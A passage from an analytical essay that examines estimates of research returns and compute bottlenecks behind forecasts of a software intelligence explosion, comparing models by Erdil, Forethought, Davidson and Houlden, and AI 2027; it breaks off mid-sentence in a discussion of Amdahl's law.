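An estimate of r means little if the research input has no effect on progress. One check is to set λ to 0, which makes progress independent of research, and see whether the law fits the data any worse.

For Stockfish, the number of tests does help predict progress. If tests had no effect, data like these would turn up only about four times in a thousand. Erdil and colleagues also fitted versions of the model with and without an effect of tests to the first 80% of the data and compared how well they predicted the rest. The version with the effect did modestly better, giving the later data about 16 times the probability that the other version did. This doesn't show that tests cause progress, because developers may run more tests when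 they have promising ideas to try.

The other four fields don't allow this check, because a single average growth rate can't determine the law's three unknown numbers. Erdil and colleagues instead started from a deliberately vague assumption, that r was equally likely to be above or below 1 and had a 90% chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5. Updating on the one growth rate they had narrowed this range considerably, but the result is valid only if the law holds and authors are the right thing to count.

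The central estimates of λ in these four fields look suspect. They run from about 1.3 to 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. A 2020 review of earlier economic studies found instead that researchers get in each other's way to a fairly large extent. The study's estimate of r may still be reasonable if the errors in λ and β offset each other, but this hasn't been shown.

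The estimates also use a single rate of progress for each field. In computer vision, replacing that rate with either end of its 95% interval would change the simple ratio from 1.45 to about 0.5 or 3.3. The interval in the table therefore understates the uncertainty about r in computer vision, even if the law is right.

### Ideas in the wider economy

The best-known use of this law is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measure progress in the United States as a whole by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They estimate research input as a rough number of researchers, calculated by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men.

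From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year while research input grew 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a simple estimate of r, 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, got about 0.25. An r of 0.25 means each doubling of productivity takes 16 times as much new research as the last. If ideas in AI got harder to find at anything like this pace, automated researchers would soon struggle to make progress.

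But the link between research and productivity is statistically weaker here than in chess. Research input and productivity both rose so steadily that they are hard to tell apart (their correlation is 0.974). For estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research input had no effect (p = 0.13). Alexey Guzey and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that Bloom and colleagues' conclusions change under reasonable changes to the measure of research input, and the reanalysis strengthens that criticism.

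None of this makes it likely that research does nothing for productivity. Researchers could easily matter a great deal but be poorly counted by this measure. The estimate of r then depends on trusting the measure for reasons that aren't in the data.

Estimates of r also depend on the units used to measure progress. If one researcher measures progress by A and another by A², the second will report twice the growth rate and twice the r for the same history. Most of the software estimates at least use similar units, but productivity is a different kind of quantity, and doubling it would transform an economy. The threshold for accelerating growth also differs. In a simple model of the economy, higher output also pays for more capital, so growth can accelerate with an r below 1. The figure of 0.25 to 0.32 is good evidence that a large research effort can coexist with slow progress, but it would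 be a mistake to copy it into a model of AI software.

### Algorithms in general

The slow progress of ordinary algorithms may support the case for a fast takeoff, though it looks like evidence against one, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use Sherry and Thompson's finding that textbook algorithms for very large problems improved by a median of 28% a year. They estimate growth in research effort from the growth of computing as a profession. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of computer programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold and master's degrees about 20-fold. Each of these is growth of about 7% a year, within a percentage point or two. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of about 4.

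That is nearly three times the central estimate for computer vision, which improved five times as fast. A forecaster who uses algorithms in general, rather than AI, as the reference class therefore estimates slower progress but higher returns to research. On this account, ordinary algorithms progressed slowly mostly because research effort on them grew slowly.

Using logarithms instead of percentages lowers r only slightly, to 3.6. Problem size matters far more. With the same 7% growth in effort, Sherry and Thompson's median of 15% a year for problems of size 1 million gives an r of about 2.1, while their median of 6% a year for problems of size 1,000 gives about 0.9. So for the same textbooks and researchers, r can be above or below 1 depending on the problem size chosen, which has nothing to do with how hard the algorithms were to find.

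The measure of effort is the weakest part of this estimate. Most programmers never design a new algorithm, and most computer science graduates don't go into research, so the number of people working on algorithms may have grown faster or slower than the profession as a whole. If it grew 15% a year, r would be 1.8 for the largest problems. It would have to grow 28% a year to bring r down to 1, which is hard to believe over several decades but plausible for a young field over a few years.

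Even a perfect count of algorithm researchers would leave r uncertain, because the calculation compares progress on a typical problem with the growth of effort on all problems together. If researchers mostly moved to new problems, effort on the typical problem hardly grew, and r should be higher than 4. If the problems that made it into textbooks attracted unusually many researchers, r should be lower.

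A steady path also fits these algorithms badly, since a typical family improved in one or two jumps, if at all. With 7% growth in effort, r would range from near 0 for the families that barely improved to above 35 for the top 14%. Forethought itself recommends treating the figure of 4 with particular caution.

SAT solvers provide some support for the general pattern. Their r of 3.5 is based on a count of people who published on SAT solvers, which matches the field much better than a count of programming jobs would, but the rate of progress used is only a rough conversion. Computer chips also appear to have had high returns. Davidson estimated in an earlier report that the price of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research, or about five times for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Those figures are probably somewhat too high, because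 chips also got cheaper as factories grew and their workers gained experience.

Anyone who uses the 28% rate as evidence that AI software will improve slowly therefore has to explain why limited effort wasn't what held the other fields back. The calculation is too weak to show that r is really 4 in those fields, or even that it is higher than in AI. But it does show that slow progress in a reference class doesn't necessarily support scepticism about fast AI progress.

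### Whose effort counts?

When a field is new, a narrow count of its researchers usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. In the computer vision estimate, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose work concerned both computer vision and deep learning (neural networks with many layers). There were few of them in 2012, and their number then grew about 89% a year. Computer vision research was already decades old, so a count of everyone in the field would have grown more slowly. If it had grown 20% a year, for example, the simple ratio would be about 5 instead of 1.45.

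The right count of researchers depends on where the improvements came from. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, give the example of residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network. Language models such as the Transformer use them, but the idea owed a lot to work in computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who did that work. Adding every computer vision researcher would include them, but also thousands of people whose work had nothing to do with language models.

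Ho and Whitfill tried two measures for language models. The first is the number of papers that cover both language processing and deep learning. With this measure, the central estimate of r is higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and the 90% interval lies entirely above 1.

Their other measure combines staff and compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, compute grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85, which are yearly factors of 3.7 and 2.3. To combine them, they weighted each by its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Adjusting for things like company shares given to staff raises it to about 75%, and they settled on 67%. With software improving threefold a year, the result is

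r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95.

So estimates of r based on paper counts are clearly above 1, and those based on laboratory inputs are slightly below 1. The laboratory measure omits academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. But academic ideas may contribute less than their number suggests, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models until a laboratory tries them.

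Even within the laboratory measure, r is sensitive to the estimate of staff growth. Another estimate has OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year rather than 2.3-fold, which raises r from 0.95 to 1.07. In the usual takeoff model, progress slows at the first value of r and accelerates at the second.

### A faster rate for AI raises r

Since r is a ratio, any error in the rate of software progress causes a proportional error in r. The table applies four possible rates to three measures of research input. The lowest two rates cover the estimate for pre-training software at a fixed training-run size, and the highest is Ho's central estimate.

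| Yearly software progress | r, counting OpenAI's staff and compute | r, counting staff only (2.3-fold growth) | r, counting staff only (1.6-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 |

The values in the table differ by up to a factor of 14, and every rate and measure used has some support. The staff-only columns probably overstate r, because they leave out the extra compute that helped staff make progress.

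The disagreement about how much of AI's progress depended on larger training runs therefore affects a takeoff forecast in two ways. A lower rate of progress means a slower start, and it also means lower returns to research, which make a later slowdown more likely.

Forethought instead adjusts r upward. Most of its estimates concern the efficiency of training, and Eth and Davidson think that improvements in post-training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess for AI is an r of roughly 1 to 4. Counting post-training is sound in principle, but the calculation also needs to include the people and money that went into it. If that effort grew faster than the rest of AI research, as seems likely for something so new, raising only the measure of progress makes r too high.

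Limited compute could also lower r. Davidson and Houlden treat software progress as the product of researchers' thinking and compute for experiments, and only the thinking would grow in a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate the effect on r in the simplest case, where more thinking can partly make up for a lack of compute. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, holding it fixed divides the effective r by three. That puts all their estimates below 1 and would reduce the 2.0 in the table, which assumes tenfold yearly progress, to about 0.7. The two-thirds figure comes from one company's budget, though, and assumes that laboratories spend on people and compute in proportion to what each contributes.

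More recent work hasn't removed the uncertainty. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists on how AI could speed up AI research. They found it hardest to estimate how much algorithmic progress would speed up as AI became more capable, and they call their numbers "very loose". They would like the laboratories to release more data on this, including data that outsiders can't collect.

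## How much does the choice of comparison change a takeoff forecast?

A takeoff forecast needs a starting speed for AI research and a value of r, which determines whether that speed rises or falls. A forecaster can estimate both from data on AI, both from data on other software, or one from each. In one simple model, defensible choices give results ranging from a gain of less than fourfold in the first year to an infinite gain within about two months.

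### How the feedback loop works

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, imagine a laboratory that has automated all its research and has fixed hardware. At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two.

Suppose the second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the last. Two researchers then finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Including the first doubling, these times add up to eight months, even though the model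 has infinitely many doublings.

The same reasoning works for any r. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one.

If r is exactly 1, the work and the workforce both double, and doublings come at steady intervals. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the work grows faster and progress fades. (In the examples with papers, r is about 1.7 when progress accelerates and 0.6 when it fades.)

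Let q be the ratio 2^(1/r − 1) and T the time for the first doubling. Then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q).

When q is less than 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds T / (1 − q), which is the model's infinite point.

### One first doubling, three values of r

Forethought estimates that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. The six-month figure is a compromise between 8 months for training efficiency and about 4 months for the efficiency of running a trained model. The 4-month figure is based on falling prices, which also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

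Suppose the first doubling after automation takes one month, a sixfold speed-up. With the returns found for the chess engine Stockfish (r = 0.825), each doubling takes 16% longer than the last, and software doubles about 7 times in the first year, a gain of about 150-fold. With the returns for linear programming solvers (r of about 1.1), each doubling takes 6% less time than the last, and software doubles about 21 times in the first year, a gain of about 2-million-fold. With the returns for computer vision (r of about 1.4), each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, and the software level in the model becomes infinite after about 5.6 months.

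The gap between 150-fold and 2-million-fold comes from a difference in r of less than 0.3. The 90% interval for linear programming alone runs from 0.25 to 3.10, so a forecaster can't use the data to determine which of the three results to expect.

A slower starting rate delays the infinite point even if r stays at 1.4. The median textbook algorithm in Sherry and Thompson's study improved 28% a year on very large problems, which is a doubling every 34 months. The same sixfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 5.6 months. Later doublings shrink as before, so the infinite point comes after about 31 months, compared with 5.6 months from the faster starting rate.

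| Returns from | r | First doubling | Gain in the first year | Infinite point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.825 | 1 month | 150-fold | Never |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1 month | 2-million-fold | 16 months |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1 month | No limit | 5.6 months |
| Computer vision, starting from 28% a year | 1.4 | 5.6 months | 5-fold | 31 months |

The chess case stays ahead of the slow starter in the last row for about 28 months, even though the slow starter's progress accelerates and the chess case's doesn't. Whether r is above 1 determines what eventually happens, but the starting rate can matter more over the year or so that counts as a fast takeoff.

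Software can't improve infinitely, so the infinite point is better understood as the latest date by which the growth model must have stopped describing reality. In the computer vision case, the 20th doubling comes after software has improved half-a-million-fold, and it takes 17 hours, which is too short to train or properly test a large model. Physical limits, training time or a shortage of compute would slow progress long before then.

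It may stop much earlier. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that economists developed the underlying law for economies where research and productivity grow a few percent a year. A takeoff forecast applies it to a workforce that grows by powers of ten.

### Changing the rate usually changes r

The 31-month case uses the starting rate of textbook algorithms and the returns, r, of computer vision. This is useful for isolating the effect of the starting rate, but it makes an odd forecast because a field's r depends on its rate of progress. Someone who thinks textbook algorithms are the right comparison should use their r too, which Forethought tentatively puts at about 4. With that r and a first doubling of 5.6 months, the infinite point comes after about 14 months. Switching completely from computer vision to textbook algorithms therefore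 delays the infinite point by about eight months, compared with more than two years if only the starting rate is switched.

Changing the estimate of AI's own past software progress has the opposite effect, because a lower estimate reduces both the starting rate and r. The next table applies the same sixfold speed-up to the four rates considered earlier and shows the r that each implies if effort is measured by OpenAI's staff and compute.

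| Software progress before automation | r | First doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.35 | 3.4 months | 3.5-fold in the first year |
| 2-fold a year | 0.60 | 2 months | 10-fold in the first year |
| 3-fold a year | 0.95 | 1.3 months | 300-fold in the first year |
| 10-fold a year | 2.0 | 0.6 months | Infinite point after 2 months |

All four rows describe the same history of language models, yet they differ far more than the two forecasts that took everything from computer vision or everything from textbook algorithms. How fast AI software itself improved therefore matters at least as much to this model as whether other software is a fair comparison. (Holding compute for experiments fixed would lower r in every row.)

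### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden built a more realistic version of the toy model and ran it many times with randomly drawn inputs. The simulation starts when a laboratory can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

The first input is how much this would speed up software progress compared with 2020–2024. Five AI researchers estimated, on average, that AI progress overall would be about five times faster, which Davidson and Houlden double to tenfold for software alone. The same researchers' separate estimates of the gains from fewer bugs, smaller experiments and so on combine to 28-fold for software. A simple economic formula gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because less capable AI systems will already have made many of the easy improvements.

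Their median r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4, because more efficient training also yields more capable AI and the original estimate leaves out post-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for improvements that work only on bigger hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements will be harder to find by the time AI automates research.

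The reduction in r from 3 to 1.7 is doubtful. It comes from multiplying r by 9/16, the ratio of Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month doubling time for image recognition to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware. But Erdil and Besiroglu attributed it partly to the easy target of matching AlexNet's performance, and their own estimate at a harder fixed level was 5.4 months. Without this step, the final r would be about 2.1 instead of 1.2.

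The model also limits how good software can get. Human learning takes roughly 10^24 FLOP of brain activity, while Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate research will take around 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that matching human learning would improve training efficiency by 2 to 6 powers of ten. They add another 4 to 10 for ways an AI could do better than the brain, such as studying far more material than fits into a lifetime, learning from better teaching, or sharing what it knows directly with copies of itself. The total is 6 to 16 powers of ten, though Davidson and Houlden say their estimates for the separate items are mostly guesses. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

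Progress also accelerates more gently than in the toy model. The rule is

time for the next doubling = 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) × time for the last one,

where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of researchers suddenly doubles. The toy model in effect sets p to 1. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.3, because researchers duplicate each other's work and thinking is only one of the inputs. This makes a big difference. With r at 1.4 and a first doubling of one month, the infinite point moves from 5.6 months to about 17, even before the limit on software has any effect.

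In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. The same gains happen within four months in 41% and 12% of simulations. Davidson and Houlden round these to one significant figure and advise against trusting more precision than that. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model barely changes the results. Starting the simulation earlier, with AI that automates research gradually, raises the chance of at least ten years' progress in one year from 18% to 32%, partly because that version starts with a higher r and a more distant limit.

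### What produces the 60%?

The one-year results depend little on acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and growing compute have each supplied half of recent AI progress. With compute fixed, making three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years of software progress, so software must improve at six times its past rate. Their distribution for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance that it exceeds sixfold. If software kept its initial pace for the year, with no feedback loop, the chance of three years' progress would be almost exactly what the full model gives.

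| Overall progress | Time allowed | Speed-up needed | Chance from initial speed-up alone | Chance in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 6-fold | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 20-fold | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 18-fold | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 60-fold | 0% | 12% |

Progress accelerates in some simulations and fades in others, and over a year the two effects roughly cancel out. With every input at its median, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, and progress slows from then on. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 32 times if it had kept its initial pace. Acceleration matters much more over four months, where it roughly doubles the chance of three years' progress. Ten years' progress in that time would be impossible without acceleration, because even the largest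 initial speed-up is well below the 60-fold speed-up required.

So the much-quoted 60% depends mainly on the initial speed-up, and the evidence for that speed-up is a few surveys and a formula. The 60% is weaker evidence about whether AI progress would feed on itself. Someone who expects a threefold initial speed-up should put the chance of three years' progress in one year well below 60%, even if they are confident that r is above 1.

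### What is a year of progress?

Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software has been doubling every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. They also say that effective compute for training has grown about tenfold a year and that software supplied half of this growth. Half the doublings in a tenfold gain amount to about 3.2-fold growth. These figures make it look as though software alone grew faster than the total that includes it.

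These figures use different units. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, then shorten this to 6 months to include post-training. That is fourfold a year, reasonably close to 3.2-fold. But their model measures software by its value as a workforce, so software doubles when it becomes as useful as twice as many copies of the same AI. More efficient training can produce a more capable AI, which is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, so in their model software doubles every three months instead of every six.

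The 16-fold figure doesn't belong in a table with the rates for chess engines and planning solvers, because those rates measure savings in computing power. The comparable figure is fourfold, and it includes a guess about post-training.

How much improvement counts as a "year of progress" depends on the annual rate used for comparison. A thousandfold gain is 3 years of progress at ten times a year, just over 6 years at three times a year, and about 28 years at 28% a year. "Twenty-eight years of software progress in one year" sounds much more extreme than "three years of AI progress in one year", but both can describe the same gain. Three years of progress at 28% a year, however, is only about a doubling.

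Measuring progress in years at the recent rate also hides the effect of the base rate. Davidson and Houlden calculate the first doubling time by dividing the recent doubling time by the speed-up, then measure the resulting progress in years at the recent rate. If software had been doubling every 12 months instead of every 3, the simulated year would contain a quarter as many doublings, but each would count for four times as much of a year. Apart from changes in acceleration and the distance to the limit, the chance of three years' progress would stay at about 60%, but those three years would contain 3 doublings instead of 12.

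Showing that recent AI progress was slower than people think would therefore make the 60% less alarming without refuting it. Davidson and Houlden give two examples of three years of progress, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) and from GPT-3.5 to o3. These are easier to imagine than a thousandfold gain, but how much progress a year represents still depends on the period. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, three years at the rate before April 2024 would add about 24 points, and three years at the later rate would add about 45.

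### Asking how long people would need

The AI 2027 forecast mostly avoids growth rates. Its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, set out a series of milestones and estimate how long human researchers would take to get from each one to the next with fixed hardware and no help from AI. They then divide that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which does the programming for AI research as well as a company's best engineer but much faster and in many copies. The forecast assumes it arrives in March 2027. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than the best human researchers. The fourth is artificial superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at every mental task.

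| Step from the previous milestone | Human time (80% interval) | Speed-up, start to end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The speed-up rises smoothly during each step. If people would need H years and the speed-up goes from a to b, then

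time with AI = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the second step, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years. The median times for the steps add up to about nine months. The forecast's median for all the steps together is about 13 months, because each step has a small chance of being very slow, and those chances add up.

This forecast, unlike Davidson and Houlden's one-year results, depends heavily on the speed-up rising as AI gets better at research. Going by the medians, people would need 118 years to complete the three steps. With a constant fivefold speed-up, they would still take almost 24 years.

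Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 4 years for the first step by considering several possibilities. One is that the missing skills need only new training exercises, and another is that they need a scientific discovery. For the second step they used a formula. They guess that by the time an AI matches a typical researcher at a leading company, the field will have done the equivalent of 10 years of research at its 2025 pace, and that people would need another 5 years to build an AI that matches the best researcher. Total research would then have grown by half, from 10 years to 15. The jump from the best researcher to a superintelligent one is twice as big, so total research must grow by half twice more, from 15 years to almost 34, which takes another 19 years.

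The answer is very sensitive to the guess of 5 years. If people needed 10 years, total research would double instead of growing by half, and the next step would take them 60 years instead of 19. With the same speed-ups, an AI workforce would need about 11 months for that step instead of three and a half months.

The original guess also implies an r of about 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer the higher figure because they think efficiency studies miss the value of new abilities. They doubt, for example, that Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players ever, could match the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. If some software gains have no equivalent in extra effort or compute, a measure of compute savings can't capture them. But the same argument makes r hard to estimate from any past record, and it supports a value higher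 than 1.2, but not 4 specifically.

Other forecasters given the same milestones expected slower progress. Four professionals from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for the first step, and three of them gave about a year for the second. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and they published a revised model.

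### What each forecast takes from 2018–2025

The toy model's starting rate comes largely from the period from 2018 to 2025. The study behind the 8-month doubling time covers language models from 2012 to 2023, and the price data behind the 4-month doubling time starts in late 2021. The returns come from other software or from an earlier kind of AI: chess from 2013 to 2024, linear programming from 1998 to 2018 and image recognition from 2012 to 2022. The sixfold speed-up is a rough guess that isn't based on any historical record.

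Davidson and Houlden rely more on recent AI progress. Their figures for the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, the half of that growth due to software, and the three-month doubling time are all based on roughly these years. They express the initial speed-up as a multiple of the pace in 2020–2024. They start their estimate of r from image recognition and then adjust it mostly by judgement. They base the limit on software on comparisons with the human brain, but convert it into years of progress at the recent rate.

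AI 2027 uses no measured rate of software progress, but it still depends on the recent past. Its guess of 10 years of accumulated research is a judgement about how much of the field's work happened recently. Its forecasters also expect people to overcome scientific obstacles within years rather than decades, because that is what happened over the past decade. The speed-ups come mainly from surveys, including one in which eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster their company would move if everyone were as good as its best people.

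Anyone who thinks recent progress owed a lot to growing compute would want to lengthen the estimates of how long the steps would take humans, which would lengthen the estimates with AI in proportion. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify fixed hardware, so they may already have allowed for this. If they hadn't, and had assumed that software improves threefold a year, the nine-month total from adding up the steps would grow to about 15 months if software improved twofold a year, about 25 months at 1.5-fold, and more than three years at 28%.

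## Does a rate set by human researchers still apply once AI does the research?

The long records of software progress all describe work done mostly by people. Takeoff forecasts apply the rates and returns from those records to a workforce of AI systems. A laboratory could copy these systems and run them much faster than humans can think. One objection is that nobody has observed such a workforce, so it belongs to none of the reference classes.

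The objection doesn't clearly favour fast or slow takeoff. The usual law of motion treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If cleverness matters more than numbers, the human record could badly underestimate what very capable AI would do, but it could also overestimate what many copies of a mediocre AI would do. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. They add that the law puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes.

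People who think the human rate still applies can argue that much of what slows AI research does not depend on who does it. Laboratories still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

The law of motion partly separates the effect of the problems from the effect of the workforce. Its exponent β, which describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, depends mostly on the problems, so a value measured on people might also apply to AI. Its exponent λ, which falls when researchers duplicate each other's work, depends on the workforce. Thousands of copies of one model could duplicate far more work than thousands of people with different training. Halving λ would cut Davidson and Houlden's median r from 1.2 to 0.6. But most historical estimates give only the ratio of λ to β, so a forecaster can't keep the human β and substitute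 a new λ.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of compute?

In a software intelligence explosion, the supply of research labour soars while compute for experiments stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

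K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, careful thought can take the place of experiments, for instance by picking better ones. If σ is below 1, research effort runs into a ceiling that only more compute can raise. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

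The table shows what happens if labour grows 1,000-fold, compute stays fixed, and the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Growth in research effort | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | r above 1 |
| 1 | 32-fold | r above 2 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | Improvements get easier to find |
| 0 | None | Improvements get easier to find |

If σ is 0.5, even infinite labour would only double research effort, so progress could accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

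They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. In the simplest version of the model, σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute good substitutes.

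Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models because smaller ones don't reveal what works at full scale. Each experiment would therefore take more compute as models grow. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

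The same data therefore support either a strong feedback loop or none, depending on whether researchers need compute in general or near-frontier experiments. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, but a near-frontier experiment got more expensive.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. Calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, below the threshold, although they say that alternative versions gave qualitatively similar results.

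Small experiments matter so much here because a laboratory can run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of full size with the compute needed for one at full size. If AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small ones, they could keep increasing the number of useful experiments without more hardware. Human experience is discouraging, though. Ho's review for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale.

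### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful inventions they come up with. They would also test how often methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. But testing at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests randomly varying staff and compute between teams, or using AI agents in place of the extra staff to save money. An even cheaper option is for laboratories to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling researchers alone helped very little and doubling both helped a lot, that would point to a bottleneck.

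One small experiment has compared AI and human research directly. Contributors compete to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. METR interviewed contributors and estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on running the agent and its experiments. The returns to spending on people diminished much more slowly. We would expect this pattern if AI uses up the easy improvements quickly, so AI labour may not have the same returns as human labour. But the agent's result comes from a single run on one task, and a better agent might find harder improvements.

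### Who gets the credit for larger training runs?

Even if researchers didn't need more experiments, training runs might still limit their progress. Ho argues that the usual takeoff models treat software progress as the result of researchers' work, or of that work and their experiments, and that none he knows of includes growth in training compute as a cause. If the growing savings from scale-dependent improvements are counted as the researchers' achievement, the estimate of r will be too high.

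Ho also gives reasons why the problem might not be fatal. His own high estimate of software progress pushes r back up. Automated researchers might also make rapid progress without larger training runs, either by building better training exercises or by discovering methods that save a lot of compute at the current scale. He suspects that such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already.

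In answer to that last point, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount of it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The human record doesn't show who is right, because the leading laboratories haven't had to work for years with fixed hardware. Academic groups come closer, but Ho and Whitfill couldn't find out how much compute those groups have used over time. Ho leans towards strong bottlenecks. Reviewing the evidence made him think an explosion less likely, though still possible.

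### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert, who has trained language models, expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential because laboratories will waste more and more effort as they add agents and compute.

He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals at once. He estimates that in post-training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about software that would design neural networks automatically,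 but it never changed his job.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. He appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n),

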